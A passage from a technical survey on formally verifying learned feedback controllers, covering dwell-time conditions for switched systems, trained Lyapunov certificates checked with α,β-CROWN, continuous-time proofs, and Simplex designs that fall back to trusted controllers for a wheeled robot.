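The controller can also be made safe to switch by requiring a minimum stay in each mode, known as a dwell time. Suppose that each function falls by a factor of 1 − κ per step while its mode is active, and that no function is ever more than μ times as large as another in the same state. After a stay of N steps followed by a switch, the new function is at most

μ(1 − κ)ᴺ

times the old one's value at the start of the stay. If this factor is below 1, the system settles however often it switches.

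With V₁ and V₂ above, μ = 5 and κ = 0.2, so the formula requires stays of at least eight steps. Two steps are enough, because each mode reaches zero by then. Replacing the 5 in both functions with 17 gives μ = 17 and a decrease to 4/17 of the previous value at each step. The factor for N = 2 is then 16/17, which is below 1, so the formula gives the true minimum of two steps. A long required dwell time may therefore reflect a poor choice of certificate rather than a real danger.

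Ordinary code can enforce a dwell time with a timer, and the analysis then has to include the timer in the state. A learned mode predictor does not guarantee a dwell time by itself. The F1/10 controller, for example, can leave a mode after one step. Forcing it to stay longer would help a stability proof but could be dangerous if the predictor had picked the wrong mode.

### Verifying learned certificates

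Finding a certificate by hand is difficult for a system with a neural network controller, so researchers train a second network as the certificate. Abate describes a procedure that trains this network on sampled states, then uses a solver and the full model of the system to check the conditions for all states. States that violate a condition become new training examples. Abate contrasts this with replacing the continuous system by a finite graph of states, which can become too large to analyse.

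A certificate that satisfies every training example may still be hard to verify. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024, since revised) address this in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* by training directly on the verifier's bounds. They divide the box of states into cells, bound the worst violation of the conditions in each cell, and adjust the controller and V to reduce that bound. They split any cell where they can't yet prove that the conditions hold. Another term in the training objective rewards a large region, because a tiny one would satisfy the conditions trivially.

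After training, α,β-CROWN starts from the same cells. The table compares its running times with those for controllers trained on counterexamples, by Junlin Wu and colleagues for the cart and Lujie Yang and colleagues for the others. The last column divides the volume of the new certified region by the volume of the box:

| System (discrete time) | Variables | Earlier method | New method | Share of box certified |
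|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 88% |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 2.2 min | 2.7 s | 8% |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | no result | 16 s | 0.9% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 1.0% |
| Planar quadrotor, estimated state | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 0.1% |

In the last system, the controller receives only part of the state, and the eight variables include its estimation errors. Training ended with 20 million cells, 94% of which needed no further splitting, but α,β-CROWN still examined 2.7 billion subproblems. Without the cells from training, it hadn't finished after 12 hours.

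Geometry partly explains the shrinking shares, since even a ball that touches every side of a six-dimensional cube fills only 8% of it. Shi and colleagues name the small number of variables as a limitation of their work and of earlier work on the same problem.

#### Continuous time

Continuous motion is harder to verify because the decrease condition multiplies the slope of V by the plant's velocity, and linear bounds on products are loose. If two numbers a and b each lie in [−1, 1], the best linear lower bounds on their product equal −1 at a = b = 0, where the product is 0.

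*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) extends α,β-CROWN to bound these slopes. The method requires V to decrease wherever it lies between two levels c₁ and c₂, and checks that no run with V ≤ c₂ can leave through the sides of the box. Together, these conditions ensure that every run starting with V ≤ c₂ reaches the smaller set V ≤ c₁ and stays there. The method doesn't require V to decrease below c₁ because a trained V may not have its minimum exactly at the target.

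If the verifier finds a counterexample close to c₁ or c₂, it moves that level to exclude the counterexample. The cells it has already proved remain valid because the new condition covers fewer states, so it doesn't have to restart the proof for each pair of levels.

On systems with two variables, α,β-CROWN took 3 to 4 seconds, while the solver dReal, a common choice in earlier work, took between two minutes and eleven hours. For the cart with four variables, α,β-CROWN took 21 hours and dReal returned no result. The proof for the planar quadrotor took 58 hours and shows only that the system never leaves the set V ≤ 0.2, not that it converges.

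The cart's 21 hours are not directly comparable with the 2.7 seconds for the discrete-time version, because the continuous-time region is more than 200 times larger. Still, continuous-time proofs clearly become difficult at fewer variables than discrete-time proofs do. For a quadrotor with 12 variables, more than a million simulated runs all converged, but there is no proof because searches often still found states that violated the certificate's conditions.

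Li and colleagues report that two earlier methods didn't ensure that the controller's command at the target holds the system still. Without such a command, the system has no resting point there, so the claimed proofs of convergence are unsound.

None of these benchmark controllers switches modes, but the either-or format of α,β-CROWN could accommodate ones that do. For each mode i and every state in the box, the verifier would have to prove that another mode has a better score, that V(x) ≥ ρ, or that running mode i decreases V and keeps the system in the box. Each additional mode adds a network and a set of score differences to bound.

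### Switching to a trusted controller

A Simplex design pairs the learned controller with a simpler, trusted one, and a decision module in ordinary code chooses between them. The proof covers the trusted controller and the switches, so the design requires no proof about the learned controller.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) use several trusted controllers for a wheeled robot that must stay within a metre of its path. For each controller, they find an ellipsoid of small position and heading errors in which neighbouring runs converge. They then divide the surrounding states into cells and use Taylor models to find the cells from which the robot reaches the ellipsoid without exceeding the one-metre limit. These cells form the controller's recoverable region.

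The decision module follows three rules:

- It predicts the state after the learned controller's next command, and allows the command only if that state is in some trusted controller's recoverable region. Otherwise, the trusted controller that passed the previous check takes over.
- During recovery, it may switch to another trusted controller only if that one has a shorter worst-case recovery time and its region contains the predicted state. This limits the number of switches.
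- It returns control to the learned controller once the robot is well inside the ellipsoid. The distance between the two switching boundaries prevents rapid switching back and forth.

The first rule keeps the robot recoverable at every step, provided that the prediction is correct and the robot stays safe between checks. But the published algorithm doesn't check the first command the learned controller gives after regaining control, so a complete proof must also show that no single command can take the robot from the inner part of the ellipsoid out of the recoverable region.

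Jäger and colleagues also argue that no dwell time is necessary after recovery, because the function that defines the ellipsoid is a common Lyapunov function. This function decreases under the trusted controller for all the path curvatures they consider, but they do not show that it decreases under the learned controller. The robot could therefore alternate between the two controllers indefinitely without settling, even if it stayed safe.

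A more serious gap concerns paths whose curvature changes. Jäger and colleagues compute a recoverable region for each range of curvature. While driving, the decision module intersects the regions for all the ranges that the robot may meet during recovery. They say that this also guarantees recovery when the curvature changes on the way, but that doesn't follow. With the matrices A₁ and A₂, each mode alone recovers from every state, so the intersection contains every state, yet alternating the modes makes the system diverge. Repeating the reachability analysis with a curvature that can vary across all the relevant ranges would close the gap.

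The decision module itself needs little computing time, 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. Jäger and colleagues tested the design in simulation and on a physical robot, using a learned controller that imitates recorded driving.

A safety filter is another way to protect a system from an unverified controller. It changes each unsafe command as little as possible. The filter uses a control barrier function h, which guarantees that each state where h ≥ 0 has at least one permitted command that is safe. Li and colleagues show in their tutorial that if the plant's velocity depends linearly on the command, the verifier needs to check only the corners of the set of permitted commands. Jäger and colleagues prefer Simplex because small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can repeatedly turn a filter on and off.

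### Choosing between fixed points and certificates

A fixed-point analysis doesn't require an initial guess at an invariant and can start from any controller and any set of initial states. It fails if the abstract domain contains no suitable invariant, or if each round adds more approximation error than the controller removes. Its progress is harder to predict when the abstract transformers aren't monotone or the abstract domain has no smallest join.

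A certificate requires a proof about only one step, so errors don't accumulate over time. But training may not find a valid certificate, and the verifier may not finish if there are many variables. The successful studies trained the controller and the certificate together, so their results are little evidence of how well this works for existing controllers. A state that violates a certificate's conditions isn't evidence of an unsafe run, because a different certificate might work.

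A proof can also combine the two approaches, as the robot's recovery proof does. A certificate covers the long-term behaviour near the path, and reachability analysis covers the limited time the robot needs to get there.

Near a learned mode boundary, fixed-point analysis and certificate checking both have to consider every mode that is possible in a cell, and both need a safety margin. Only fixed-point analysis carries the resulting sets into the next round, where they may meet a boundary again. Multiple Lyapunov functions also need slack at the switches. If Vᵢ and Vⱼ are equal exactly on the boundary, one may exceed the other on either side of it, where the verifier can't rule out a switch.

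An invariant that stays away from the boundary avoids these difficulties. After the vehicle's first step, the mode predictor has to be right only for offsets of at least 1 in absolute value, so its mistakes near 0 no longer matter. Collision avoidance systems change their advice during an encounter, so their invariants usually have to cross mode boundaries, as Julian and Kochenderfer's invariant for HorizontalCAS does.
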